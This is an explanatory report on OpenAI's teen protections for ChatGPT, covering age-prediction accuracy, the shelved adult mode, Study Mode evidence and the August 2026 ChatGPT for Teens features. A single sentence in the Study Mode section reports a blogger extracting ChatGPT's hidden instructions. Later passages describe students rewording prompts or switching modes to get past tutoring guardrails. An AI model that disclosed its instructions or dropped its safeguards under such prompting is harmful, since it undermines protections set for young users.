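But OpenAI is much more likely to hear from the adults it misclassifies. Soon after the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were annoyed at being stuck in the teen version. A 14-year-old with an adult account is unlikely to complain. OpenAI also shows no adverts on accounts that it treats as teenagers', so each misclassified adult could cost it some revenue. The complaints and the lost revenue both give OpenAI a reason to set a higher threshold for treating an account as a teenager's, which would miss more teenagers.

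### How often the system is wrong

The best-known error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, covering the same story, put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would have had the adult version.

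That multiplication is rough, because many of those 100 million had presumably given their real age, so OpenAI did not need to predict it. If they were also in the group OpenAI tested, the 12 per cent figure could make the system look better than it is at finding teenagers who lie about their age, who are the ones OpenAI most needs it to find.

The Next Web (2026) reported an error rate of about 10 per cent in internal testing and took it to mean that the system could misclassify one in ten users. This figure may be a rounded version of the same result or may measure something else. In the worked example, the system misses 12 per cent of teenagers but misclassifies only 5.7 per cent of all accounts, so the two rates are not interchangeable.

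OpenAI gave no error rate in its January post or on its November help page, where it said only that age prediction "is not perfect". In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute complained that the company had not published safety data on individual features that outsiders could use to check its claims. The most useful figures would be the share of teenagers claiming to be adults whom the system detects, how long it takes to detect them, and the share of adults it mistakenly flags as under 18.

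The institute ran its own test on the accounts it had registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about locker combinations, summer camp, starting puberty and needing their parents' permission. Eventually they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school. OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask anyone to verify their age.

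ChatGPT's replies did reflect the age they gave. "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," it replied in one chat quoted by Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. But OpenAI still treated the account as an adult's. The institute warned that parents who saw such a reply might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

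The test covered only a few accounts for a week, so it doesn't give an error rate. The accounts were also new, and OpenAI's model partly relies on patterns that take time to appear, so it might have flagged them as under 18 after a month. But that would still leave a 13-year-old in the adult version for a month, and it is hard to see why the system needed to wait for subtle patterns once the user had repeatedly given her age.

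Moving an account the moment someone types "I'm 13" could misclassify an adult who is writing a story or asking a question on behalf of a child. OpenAI could allow for this by asking users to confirm their age when such statements keep appearing. Fowler, whose institute ran the test, wanted OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or else require stronger age checks before letting people in.

Some errors would remain even if OpenAI analyzed accounts better. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that family computers and other shared devices can mix signals from different users, so the model may judge a child by an adult's profile and give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out. OpenAI has no stated age or account history for those sessions.

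### The planned adult-content mode

OpenAI also wanted to know users' ages so that it could offer erotic content only to adults. In October 2025, a month after announcing age prediction, Altman said ChatGPT would allow such content for adults who verified their age. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban said the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters, according to Fortune (2025). Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, also questioned how the company would keep children from seeing it. OpenAI replied that it was building an age prediction system.

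OpenAI worked on age prediction and an "adult mode" at the same time. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said in December that she expected the adult mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI launched age prediction in January, it said the system would protect teenagers and let the company "treat adults like adults".

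The adult mode would have made mistaking a teenager for an adult more serious. A 15-year-old with an adult account already lacked the teen protections, but ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone. With the adult mode, that teenager could have gained access to sexual conversations. More teenagers might also have lied about their age to use it.

OpenAI could have reduced this risk by requiring everyone who wanted the adult mode to verify their age, as Altman's original promise suggested. Then only people who chose erotic content would have had to give up some privacy. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. If so, the error rate of age prediction was a strong reason not to launch the adult mode.

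OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan for other reasons when the company briefed them on it in January 2026. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Employees and investors also worried about the effects of sexual AI content on society.

In late March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It had not abandoned the idea, but the mode still had no launch date in September, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported. OpenAI kept using age prediction for its other purpose, protecting teenagers.

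### The privacy objections

Many adults dislike having to prove their age because software has wrongly classified them as under 18. Those who complained to TechRadar's reporters or online worried that getting their normal access back would invade their privacy. They had already told OpenAI their age, and now had to show another company their face or passport.

Age prediction reduces privacy even for people who never see a verification screen. To find the teenagers, OpenAI has to analyse adults' activity too, including what they talk about and when. There is no simple switch to turn prediction off. Someone who objects can email the company or, if their account has the option, stop the predictions by verifying their age, which requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID.

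OpenAI's main answer is that it ranks teenagers' safety above privacy, and Altman thought the loss of privacy for adults was a worthwhile tradeoff. OpenAI also points to the limits it has set on verification, such as the seven-day deletion period. Where the law doesn't require a check, adults who refuse one can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on.

This is a reasonable answer for someone who mostly wants help with spreadsheets, but less so for an adult novelist who writes about violence or sex, since the teen version may refuse material they need. The deletion rule limits the damage if someone breaks into Persona's systems, but a recent selfie or ID could still be there. OpenAI also keeps the date of birth or age estimate with an account that may contain very personal conversations.

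The Youth AI Safety Institute wanted OpenAI to treat everyone as underage until they had verified that they were adults. This would have put its supposed 19-year-olds in the teen version from the first message. In the worked example, all 90 million adults would also have to prove their age or use the teen version, compared with the 4.5 million whom prediction wrongly placed there. As a compromise, OpenAI could keep prediction for most people and require proof from those whose messages give a specific reason to doubt their age, such as repeatedly saying that they are 13.

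## Steering teenagers towards study and breaks

Besides restricting ChatGPT's answers to users it knows are teenagers, OpenAI has tried to influence what teenagers use the app for and how long they stay on it. Its main tool for this is Study Mode, which it launched on 29 July 2025, four weeks before the Raines sued. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it had built the feature "with college students in mind", but 13-year-olds with a free account could use it too.

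### One equation, two answers

Suppose a 14-year-old gives ChatGPT the equation 3x + 4 = 19 and asks for x. In its ordinary mode, ChatGPT normally subtracts 4 from both sides to get 3x = 15, divides by 3, and gives the answer x = 5. The student can copy the working without reading it.

In *I bombed algebra in high school*, Goldman (2025) describes working on the same equation in Study Mode. ChatGPT compared an equation to a balance scale, then asked her, "What do you think we should do first to start solving for x?" A student who replies "take away 4" still has to work out what is left. Dividing by 3 first also works but produces fractions, and a good tutor might let the student find that out.

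OpenAI produces this behaviour by adding written instructions to the conversation. Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to reveal them and published an extract in *OpenAI*, a post on his blog. Under these instructions, the model should ask about the student's goals and school year, guide the student with hints and small steps, and above all "NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM". If the student doesn't give a school year, the model should aim its explanations at a tenth grader (aged 15 or 16).

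OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted somewhat inconsistent results. Informal tests in *TeachLM* (2025), a paper about training a model specifically for teaching, found that Study Mode and similar features from Anthropic and Google gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and handled confusion badly.

Study Mode can still refuse a direct request to do a student's writing. For Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode*, testers asked about a detail in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, then asked for a paragraph with a few typos so that it would sound like a ninth grader. Ordinary ChatGPT wrote the paragraph with typos, while Study Mode declined and offered to help the student write it.

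But a student who got that reply could turn Study Mode off and ask again in the same conversation, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted. Parents and schools could not lock it on. Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, acknowledged this and said the company might explore such controls, particularly for institutions, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*.

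### What changed in July 2026

After almost a year without such a control, parents with linked accounts could make Study Mode the default from July 2026, so that it was on whenever their teenager started a new chat. OpenAI did not say that this would stop the teenager from turning it off. The setting should therefore help most with students who would have used Study Mode but never thought to look for it, but it will do little to change how a student uses ChatGPT when an essay is due in an hour.

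OpenAI also added study-focused starter prompts, the suggestions that appear on ChatGPT's opening screen. They are for breaking a topic into simple steps, turning notes into a study guide, making flashcards or practice questions, or checking work for evidence and clarity. The prompts work without a linked parent account, but teenagers who open the app for something else can ignore them. Homework reminders and study hours followed in August.

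ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. The third change, made in July, was to show teenagers these reminders more often. OpenAI didn't say how often they appear or how much use triggers one. The reminders encourage teenagers to step away but, unlike quiet hours, don't end the session.

OpenAI published no results with this change. It did not report, either in July or when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, whether teenagers who saw the reminders stopped sooner or spent less time on the app over a week. It could test this by randomly varying how often the reminders appear and comparing how long people stay. An average would not be enough, because the reminders might work well on someone idly making images and fail with a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night.

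### The evidence that Study Mode helps

In its July post, OpenAI said that early evaluation of "tools like Study Mode" had shown "promising gains in student performance". The claim comes from a randomised study that OpenAI described on 4 March 2026 in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, which named no individual authors and said that the analysis was still under way.

The study involved more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI assigned some of them to a control group that studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The rest got one of two slightly different versions of Study Mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam. OpenAI compared the control group with everyone it had offered Study Mode, however much they used it. This is a sensible way to estimate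 the effect of a college simply making the tool available.

In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored roughly 15 per cent higher than the control group in relative terms, which would mean an average of about 69 points if the control group had averaged 60. In neuroscience, students with Study Mode also scored higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from no effect. Technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

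It is fair to call the microeconomics result "promising", but OpenAI repeated it in a post about teenagers without mentioning that the students were in college or that only one of the two exams showed a clear gain.

A bigger problem is that no group in OpenAI's study used ordinary ChatGPT, which is what teenagers would use if their parents didn't turn on Study Mode. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of the questions and hints from the effect of having AI at all.

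Standard AI tools can help people learn in some conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had about 210 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without such a tool. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain was still present a week later, although the quality of students' essays changed little.

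Those undergraduates were in a supervised room with time set aside for learning, whereas teenagers doing homework often just want to finish it. The most relevant evidence on teenagers comes from a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, described by PsyPost. Some students practised maths with a plain chatbot and others with a tutoring version. Those with the plain chatbot often asked it for the answer, and the researchers thought they were using it as a "crutch", KQED reported.

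*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, cites that trial among the evidence that general-purpose AI can improve students' work while they have it and weaken their performance once they no longer have it. The paper adds that tutoring safeguards may reduce the harm. The trial supports the idea behind Study Mode better than OpenAI's own study does, because it compares two kinds of chatbot and involves teenagers.

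The Turkish trial didn't test Study Mode. The researchers gave their tutor the correct solutions in advance, while Study Mode has to solve each problem itself unless the student uploads the answers. The plain chatbot in the trial got only half the problems right. Current models are far better at school maths, so a repeat of the trial might find that a plain chatbot does less harm.

A purpose-built tutor can also backfire. Liu and colleagues ran a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical support for this result was weaker. Students may have used the tutor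 in place of coursework that would have taught them more.

Jing Liu also studied a maths tutor called Goblins among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less, though this may be because they were keener on maths. Teachers chose the problems in Goblins, which seems an important difference from ChatGPT, where a teenager using Study Mode alone decides what to work on and when to stop.

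*Evaluation of ChatGPT Study Mode*, a preprint, surveyed experts about how well Study Mode fits theories of how students manage their own learning. It did not measure what students learned.

Better evidence about teenagers may come from Estonia, where OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The study uses a new set of measures that includes persistence and motivation as well as recall. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company inventing its own measure to show that its product works. That worry is reasonable, but a single exam score would miss a student who passes and then can't study without help. It would be reassuring if the universities published the results whatever they showed.

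Estonia's national programme had not yet reported learning outcomes when Apolitical described it. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts on its learning app, and just under half of them used it each week. OpenAI's education team was more cautious at the start of the new school year than the company had been in July. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* called research on whether AI helps learning "early and mixed".

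### Students who want the answer

Even a good chatbot tutor can't help students much if they ignore its guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI systems and found that students ignored the guidance 49 per cent of the time. Some reworded their questions to get round it. Students sought answers less on platforms that constrained the chatbot (66.5 per cent) than on an unrestricted one (92 per cent), so the constraints may have had some effect. But students also tried to extract answers more around assessments.

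*Guardrails or Roadblocks* (2026) reports an experiment with 132 programming students. Of the 30 whose assistant asked guiding questions and could see the problem, 7 (23 per cent) also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 per cent in the other groups. With so few students, that gap could be chance. A clearer result was that guiding questions became laborious when the assistant could not see the problem. Students then sent about 11 messages per problem, compared with 4 or 5 in the other groups. A teenager who types a vague question into Study Mode may find it similarly laborious.

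*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that a student who has been stuck for hours may need the answer. Someone who has failed to solve 3x + 4 = 19 five times might learn more from seeing it solved and then trying 2x + 7 = 15 alone. This is a good reason to make Study Mode a default that students can leave, although students who haven't tried the problem can leave it too.

### What teenagers use ChatGPT for

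OpenAI presents learning as a main reason for teenagers to have ChatGPT. In July it compared keeping them off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet. It reported that in a single week, nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

Those categories are wide enough to include asking what time a film starts. The figure also counts people, not messages or hours, so a girl who checks one French verb but spends every evening talking to ChatGPT about being lonely is included in the nine in ten. The figure therefore doesn't show that only one teenager in ten uses ChatGPT for company or emotional support, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for those uses.

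Counting messages can give a different impression from counting users, because most users could use ChatGPT for learning but write mostly about other things. Contractor and Reyes cite OpenAI data showing that over a quarter of college-aged adults' messages relate to learning. These users are adults, and many of their other messages presumably concern information or work.

In 2024, 26 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 told Pew Research they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before, Axios reported when Study Mode launched. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* reports that most American teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey said they used AI for companionship, and that more than half of those did so at least a few times a month.

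That survey covered all chatbots, so its results cannot be subtracted from OpenAI's figure of nine in ten. One teenager can also use ChatGPT for both purposes. If Adam Raine did homework with ChatGPT and confided in it in the same week, he would have counted that week as a teenager using it to learn.

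## What ChatGPT for Teens kept, expanded and added

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had released most of what a teen version of ChatGPT would need, one part at a time over a year. On 18 August it combined these parts under the name ChatGPT for Teens, tightened some and added a few more.

### The launch

ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of the ordinary app. It turns on automatically for users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI estimates to be under 18. In Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, Lauren Jonas, by then OpenAI's head of youth and families, explained that these users don't have to open a new account or change anything. The Next Web called it "a separate version of the chatbot", which could suggest that families have to install another app. Torney and Radesky contrasted it with YouTube Kids, which YouTube made a separate app.

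The teen version is for free and paid personal accounts. OpenAI expected to finish releasing it worldwide in about two weeks, but not until 8 September in Australia, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). OpenAI meant the teen version for learning outside the classroom and kept a separate product, ChatGPT for Teachers, for schools.

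OpenAI had already been using age prediction for about seven months when ChatGPT for Teens launched, although Engadget described the launch as OpenAI putting its system for identifying teenagers to work. Before the launch, a 15-year-old who had given her real age already had teen content limits and was covered by the Under-18 Principles. The launch added several new tools and stricter rules on how ChatGPT could relate to her.

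### Why OpenAI did not exclude teenagers

Jonas argued against barring under-18s from ChatGPT altogether in an interview with Axios, saying that without a safe space, "they're going to go to a less safe model experience".

Her argument assumes that teenagers will use chatbots whatever OpenAI does, and there is good evidence for that. ABC13's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers used AI chatbots daily and more than half had used ChatGPT. Teenagers could also easily evade a ban by entering a false birth date. A 14-year-old who did that would get the adult version, at least until OpenAI detected her age, and the adult version would be worse for her than a teen version.

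But the same reasoning applies to restrictions. If teenagers leave when OpenAI excludes them, some will also leave when it refuses a romantic roleplay or nags them about homework. OpenAI has to assume that most will put up with moderate limits, which is plausible, but it hasn't shown this. The argument is also a good reason to let a 13-year-old get help with fractions, but a weaker one for letting her confide in a chatbot every night. Axios quoted Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, as saying in 2025 that social AI companions were "not safe for kids" because their makers design them to create attachment. Teenagers can use ChatGPT as a companion too, although that is not its main purpose.

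Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company wanted the teen version to be "safe, even if you don't use parental controls", according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). This is a higher standard than OpenAI set in September 2025, when it relied on parents to link accounts.

### The features by date

OpenAI's launch post described old and new features together, so readers can easily overestimate how much was new on 18 August.

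| Feature | First available | On 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study Mode | 29 July 2025 | Kept |
| Linked accounts and parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Kept |
| Reduce sensitive content | 29 September 2025 | Kept |
| Quiet hours | 29 September 2025 | Kept, though reported as new |
| Parental alerts about self-harm | 29 September 2025 | Kept |
| Age prediction | 20 January 2026 | Kept |
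| Study Mode as a default set by parents | 13 July 2026 | Kept |
| Parental alerts about bans for violence | 13 July 2026 | Kept |
| Learning-focused starter prompts | By 16 July 2026 | Kept, though reported as new |
| More frequent break reminders for teenagers | By 16 July 2026 | Kept, though reported as new, with more emphasis on ChatGPT being an AI |
| Under-18 Principles | 18 December 2025 | Expanded |
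| Interactive visuals for maths and science | March 2026 | Expanded |
| Parental alerts about eating disorders | Between 18 August and 22 November 2026 | Announced |
| Homework reminders | 18 August 2026 | New |
| Study hours | 18 August 2026 | New |
| Warnings before some image uploads | 18 August 2026 | New |
| Introduction for new teenage users | 18 August 2026 | New |
| Teen customisation options | 18 August 2026 | New |

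Axios listed more frequent break reminders as a difference in the teen version, but OpenAI had already announced them on 16 July. Engadget listed starter prompts among the features OpenAI was introducing, but also quoted Jonas saying that teenagers already made "heavy use" of them. ABC13 reported that OpenAI was adding quiet hours, which parents had already been able to set for almost 11 months.

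Teenagers may have gained the ability to set quiet hours for themselves. ABC13 and Engadget both reported that they could, but OpenAI's own instructions describe only a parent setting them on a linked account. Such a limit could help a teenager who wants to stop chatting at midnight, though presumably they could also remove it.

ABC13's launch report added that ChatGPT suggests a break after a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within a three-hour window. This can catch long sessions but not heavy use spread over a day. A teenager who chats for 80 minutes after school and another 80 at bedtime would not get a reminder, despite using ChatGPT for 160 minutes that day.

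### Stricter rules about closeness

The most important change to ChatGPT's answers was in how it talks about itself and its relationship with the user. OpenAI's December 2025 rules barred it from immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers. OpenAI says that under the August revision, ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language with teenagers, should not encourage them to depend on it emotionally, and should not suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Axios reported that the ban covers terms of endearment, and Jonas told Engadget that the model should not call itself a friend.

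Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that nobody else understands her, and asks whether it misses her while she is at school. The August rules forbid ChatGPT from calling her "sweetheart" or saying it missed her. The December ban on romantic roleplay would not clearly rule out such a reply, because she hasn't asked for a story or a role. ChatGPT could instead answer that it is an AI and doesn't miss people, then ask what happened at school and whether there is someone there she trusts.

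According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec in October 2025. It discourages language that could isolate users of any age or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The August revision restates that aim for teenagers and adds more specific limits on wording.

Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told ABC News that the company chose those limits by looking for things a model might say that could lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. This method is practical because a developer can train a model to avoid particular phrases and check whether it does. But a teenager may also become attached because the chatbot is always available, remembers what she said last week and rarely disagrees with her, and ChatGPT could keep doing all of that without calling itself her friend.

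The rules could also make it harder for ChatGPT to comfort someone. "I'm sorry you're going through this" is an ordinary way to express sympathy, but taken literally it means that ChatGPT feels sorry. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be warm with a teenager in distress, so it has to train the model to be kind without suggesting that it suffers too. If the training is too strict, a teenager who has just admitted to hurting herself might get an impersonal reply.

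### The settings for warmth

OpenAI also gave teenagers ways to personalise the app, including accent colours, wallpapers and voices. It said these options would make ChatGPT feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship".

Some of the options might blur that line, though changing the menu's color probably won't. On a test account belonging to the Youth AI Safety Institute, a teenager could choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky, who published a screenshot of these settings, argued that a warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally regardless of what ChatGPT says about having feelings. They presented this as a hypothesis to test.

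ChatGPT users could already adjust its warmth and use of emoji by January 2026, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI. In August, OpenAI restricted what the chatbot could say about its feelings but left teenagers a setting that makes it sound more affectionate. The test account was linked to a parent and had parental controls turned on, but OpenAI lists no parental control for style or warmth. If OpenAI had removed the warmth setting from teen accounts and kept the colours and wallpapers, teenagers would have lost very little.

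### Homework reminders and study hours

OpenAI added a reminder to the teen version that can appear when a teenager seems to be trying to avoid doing an assignment. In its launch post, OpenAI says the reminder can "redirect" the student to Study Mode, which is not the default in the teen version. On its help page for the teen version, OpenAI says more mildly that the reminders "may suggest" Study Mode.

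The reminder depends on ChatGPT guessing correctly what the student is doing. The guess is easy if a student pastes in "Write 500 words on the causes of the First World War, due tomorrow". A student who asks for a short explanation of the war's causes may be curious, revising or about to copy the answer. A student who wants their own essay checked might get a reminder they don't need.

Torney and Radesky asked how easily a student could get past the reminder in the same chat, by switching modes or by logging out. They also objected that OpenAI's study tools sometimes leave teenagers to choose between getting the answer and working through it. That is a fair concern about a student in a hurry, but a reminder that students can dismiss does less harm when ChatGPT has misread the request.

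Study hours let a teenager or linked parent choose the days and times when new chats start in Study Mode. If study hours began at four, a student who opened an ordinary chat at five to four could presumably continue it, because the schedule affects only new chats. OpenAI says the schedule also doesn't apply to GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, or to Projects, which keep related chats and files together. A student might well do much of their homework in a Project, where new chats would not automatically start in Study Mode.

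Jonas told Engadget that OpenAI had run several randomised trials of Study Mode and was seeing "positive gains in performance", but she declined to give figures. Until OpenAI publishes them, her statement adds little evidence beyond the trial with college students that the company described in March.

The teen version also brings together quizzes and interactive visuals that let students change a quantity and see the effect. Engadget reported that ChatGPT could produce these visuals for more than 70 topics in March 2026 and more than 300 by August. In July, OpenAI said 18 million people a week were using its interactive maths and science material, a figure that covers users of all ages.

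Visuals can teach mistakes as vividly as facts. Torney and Radesky looked at one of OpenAI's own examples, on the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure (P) and volume (V) to its amount (n) and absolute temperature (T), with R as a constant. For example, doubling the absolute temperature of a gas sealed in a rigid container doubles its pressure. They found that moving the sliders in OpenAI's example did not show the quantities affecting one another as the law requires. One faulty example can't show how common such errors are among 300 topics, but it is worrying that OpenAI chose to publish this one.

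### Image warnings and the introduction for new users

ChatGPT now reminds teenagers to check some images for private or sensitive information before uploading them. OpenAI illustrated this with a photograph of handwritten maths notes. Such a photograph might also show the student's full name, their school or a letter lying on the desk, so the reminder could be useful even for a picture that seems harmless.

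The reminder is only a warning, so the teenager can still send the image. OpenAI has not explained which uploads trigger it. If it appears before many harmless uploads, teenagers may learn to tap past it without reading. A warning would be most useful before someone uploads an intimate photograph, but OpenAI's example doesn't show whether ChatGPT would give a stronger one then.

Teenagers also get an introduction to the app's learning and safety tools when they start. But OpenAI says that when age prediction moves users from the adult version to the teen one, they instead get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults moved by mistake need a way to correct it, but teenagers who lied about their age miss the introduction, which explains what has changed and why. OpenAI could show everyone it moves both the prompt and the introduction.

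### Alerts about eating disorders

At the launch, OpenAI said it would add eating disorders to the concerns it alerts linked parents about. ABC13 reported that these alerts would arrive "in the coming weeks", and by 22 November OpenAI had added them to its instructions for parents.

Under those instructions, reviewers look for behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and "could signal a health concern". This appears to be a lower threshold than for self-harm, where they look for a "serious" concern. OpenAI had been less clear in August, when it gave Engadget no examples of conversations about eating that would lead to an alert and said instead that any conversation indicating serious self-harm concerns could.

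Eating disorders are difficult for such a system because the same request can have different causes. A 15-year-old wrestler may ask for a meal plan before a weigh-in. Another 15-year-old may ask for almost the same plan, and a week later ask how to hide skipped dinners from her mother. A reviewer would probably need to see both messages to recognise the problem. A parent who learns of it early could help her see a doctor, but one who already criticises her weight might make things worse.

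The alerts cover only the app's ordinary chat. If a girl used ChatGPT Work to build a spreadsheet for cutting her calories each week, OpenAI would not send her mother an eating-disorder alert about it.

Jonas told Engadget that full-time OpenAI employees review whatever the company's systems flag, and that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the teenager's message. Both self-harm alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, which ended the day before the launch, took much longer. OpenAI published no figures on how often it met the target.

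### What changed by November

OpenAI revised its instructions for parents during the autumn. The 22 November version differs from the 1 August version in several ways.

| | 1 August 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings a parent can manage | 9 | 11, with Health and study hours added |
| Quiet hours | One block of time | Several blocks |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve models | Off by default | On by default |
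| Saved memories | On by default | On by default where available, but may be off in some regions |
| Reasons for an alert | Self-harm, or a ban for violence | Self-harm, disordered eating, or a ban for violence |
| Notices about ended chats and temporary suspensions | None listed | Gradually rolling out |
| Changing settings by asking ChatGPT | Not mentioned | Available for some settings |

Of these changes, only study hours certainly arrived on 18 August. In its launch post, OpenAI did not mention Health, extra blocks of quiet hours or notices about suspensions, so those changes may have come later.

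With **quiet hours**, a parent can now block ChatGPT both during the school day and overnight while leaving it available after school. There is still no limit on total time.

**Health** is a part of ChatGPT that can connect to outside sources of health data. It is on by default for eligible teenagers where OpenAI offers it, but they must choose which sources to connect and give permission. If a parent turns Health off, OpenAI disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data, but existing chats remain and the teenager can still ask general health questions. Unlinking the parent's and teenager's accounts removes the block, but the teenager must then reconnect the sources.

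**The training default** changed from off on the August page to on, as OpenAI had shown it in September 2025. OpenAI gave no explanation in either version and did not say whether an account linked in August would keep its earlier setting.

**Notices about violence** could now reach parents sooner. In July, OpenAI began telling a parent when it permanently closed a linked teenager's account over violence. It is now starting to tell some parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends the account because of a serious concern about harm to others. This may give parents a chance to talk to their child before things get worse. Only typed chats can trigger these measures, not conversations in voice mode.

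Trained reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm and eating before OpenAI sends an alert, but OpenAI says alerts about violence "may follow a different review process", so it is less clear who checks those. If ChatGPT can end a conversation automatically, a parent might get a notice before any employee has read the chat. That would be faster but would make mistakes more likely, and a mistaken warning that a child may be violent could frighten a family badly.

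Parents who link accounts during a crisis may not get alerts right away. OpenAI says it can take up to a few hours after linking before it can send any.

### A 15-year-old on four dates

The table shows what a 15-year-old who had given OpenAI her real age would have had on each of four dates. Each row adds to the one above it, and the linked column adds to the unlinked one.

| Date | No linked parent | Linked to a parent |
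|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Crisis lines, some stricter blocking for minors, break suggestions in very long sessions, and Study Mode if she turned it on | Linking did not exist |
| October 2025 | Content protections based on her stated age, though their start date and extent are unclear | Reduce sensitive content, quiet hours and other settings, and self-harm alerts |
| February 2026 | The Under-18 Principles | No major addition |
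| September 2026 | Stricter rules about closeness, more frequent breaks, homework reminders, study hours and image warnings | Study Mode and study hours set by a parent, controls for ChatGPT Work, and alerts about bans for violence, with eating-disorder alerts due |

In August 2025, ChatGPT treated teenagers only slightly differently if they gave their real age, and OpenAI had no way to tell their parents if they were in danger.

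By October 2025, linking the girl's account to a parent's made a large difference. It gave her parents alerts, though these were slow in tests that autumn, and turned on the Reduce sensitive content setting. Without a link, she did not get that setting, but she probably still had stricter limits than adults. In December, OpenAI referred to content protections that it already applied to people who said at sign-up that they were under 18, but it did not say when these had begun or how they compared with the setting for linked accounts. With or without a link, she also benefited from an update on 3 October that, according to OpenAI, helped its GPT-5 Instant model recognise and respond to distress.

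In February 2026, age prediction was new but did little for a girl who had already given her true age. It mattered much more for a classmate who had claimed to be 19. It also brought the girl a small risk, because OpenAI could now wrongly conclude from her activity that she was an adult. The Under-18 Principles were a clearer benefit to her, and they applied whether or not she had a linked parent. On 13 February, OpenAI also retired GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT.

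By September 2026, a teenager whose account wasn't linked to a parent's had most of the protections that work inside a conversation. It is hard to tell how much linking added to the content limits. In July OpenAI said it restricted subjects including graphic violence, viral challenges, body image and romantic roleplay for anyone it estimated to be under 18. In November it was still telling parents that linking "adds safeguards" on nearly the same subjects. A linked parent can also turn off "Reduce sensitive content", so a linked teenager could end up with weaker limits than an unlinked one.

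The difference in alerts between linked and unlinked accounts had grown. In October 2025, OpenAI could alert a linked parent about self-harm. By September 2026, it could also tell the parent that it had banned the girl for violence, and it would soon be able to alert them about disordered eating. If her account wasn't linked, OpenAI would still have no parent to tell, even though it knew she was 15.

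## What families, lawmakers and states asked for, and what they got

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents asked for damages and for a court order (an injunction) requiring OpenAI to make eight changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI has since made some of these changes without an order, usually in a weaker form.

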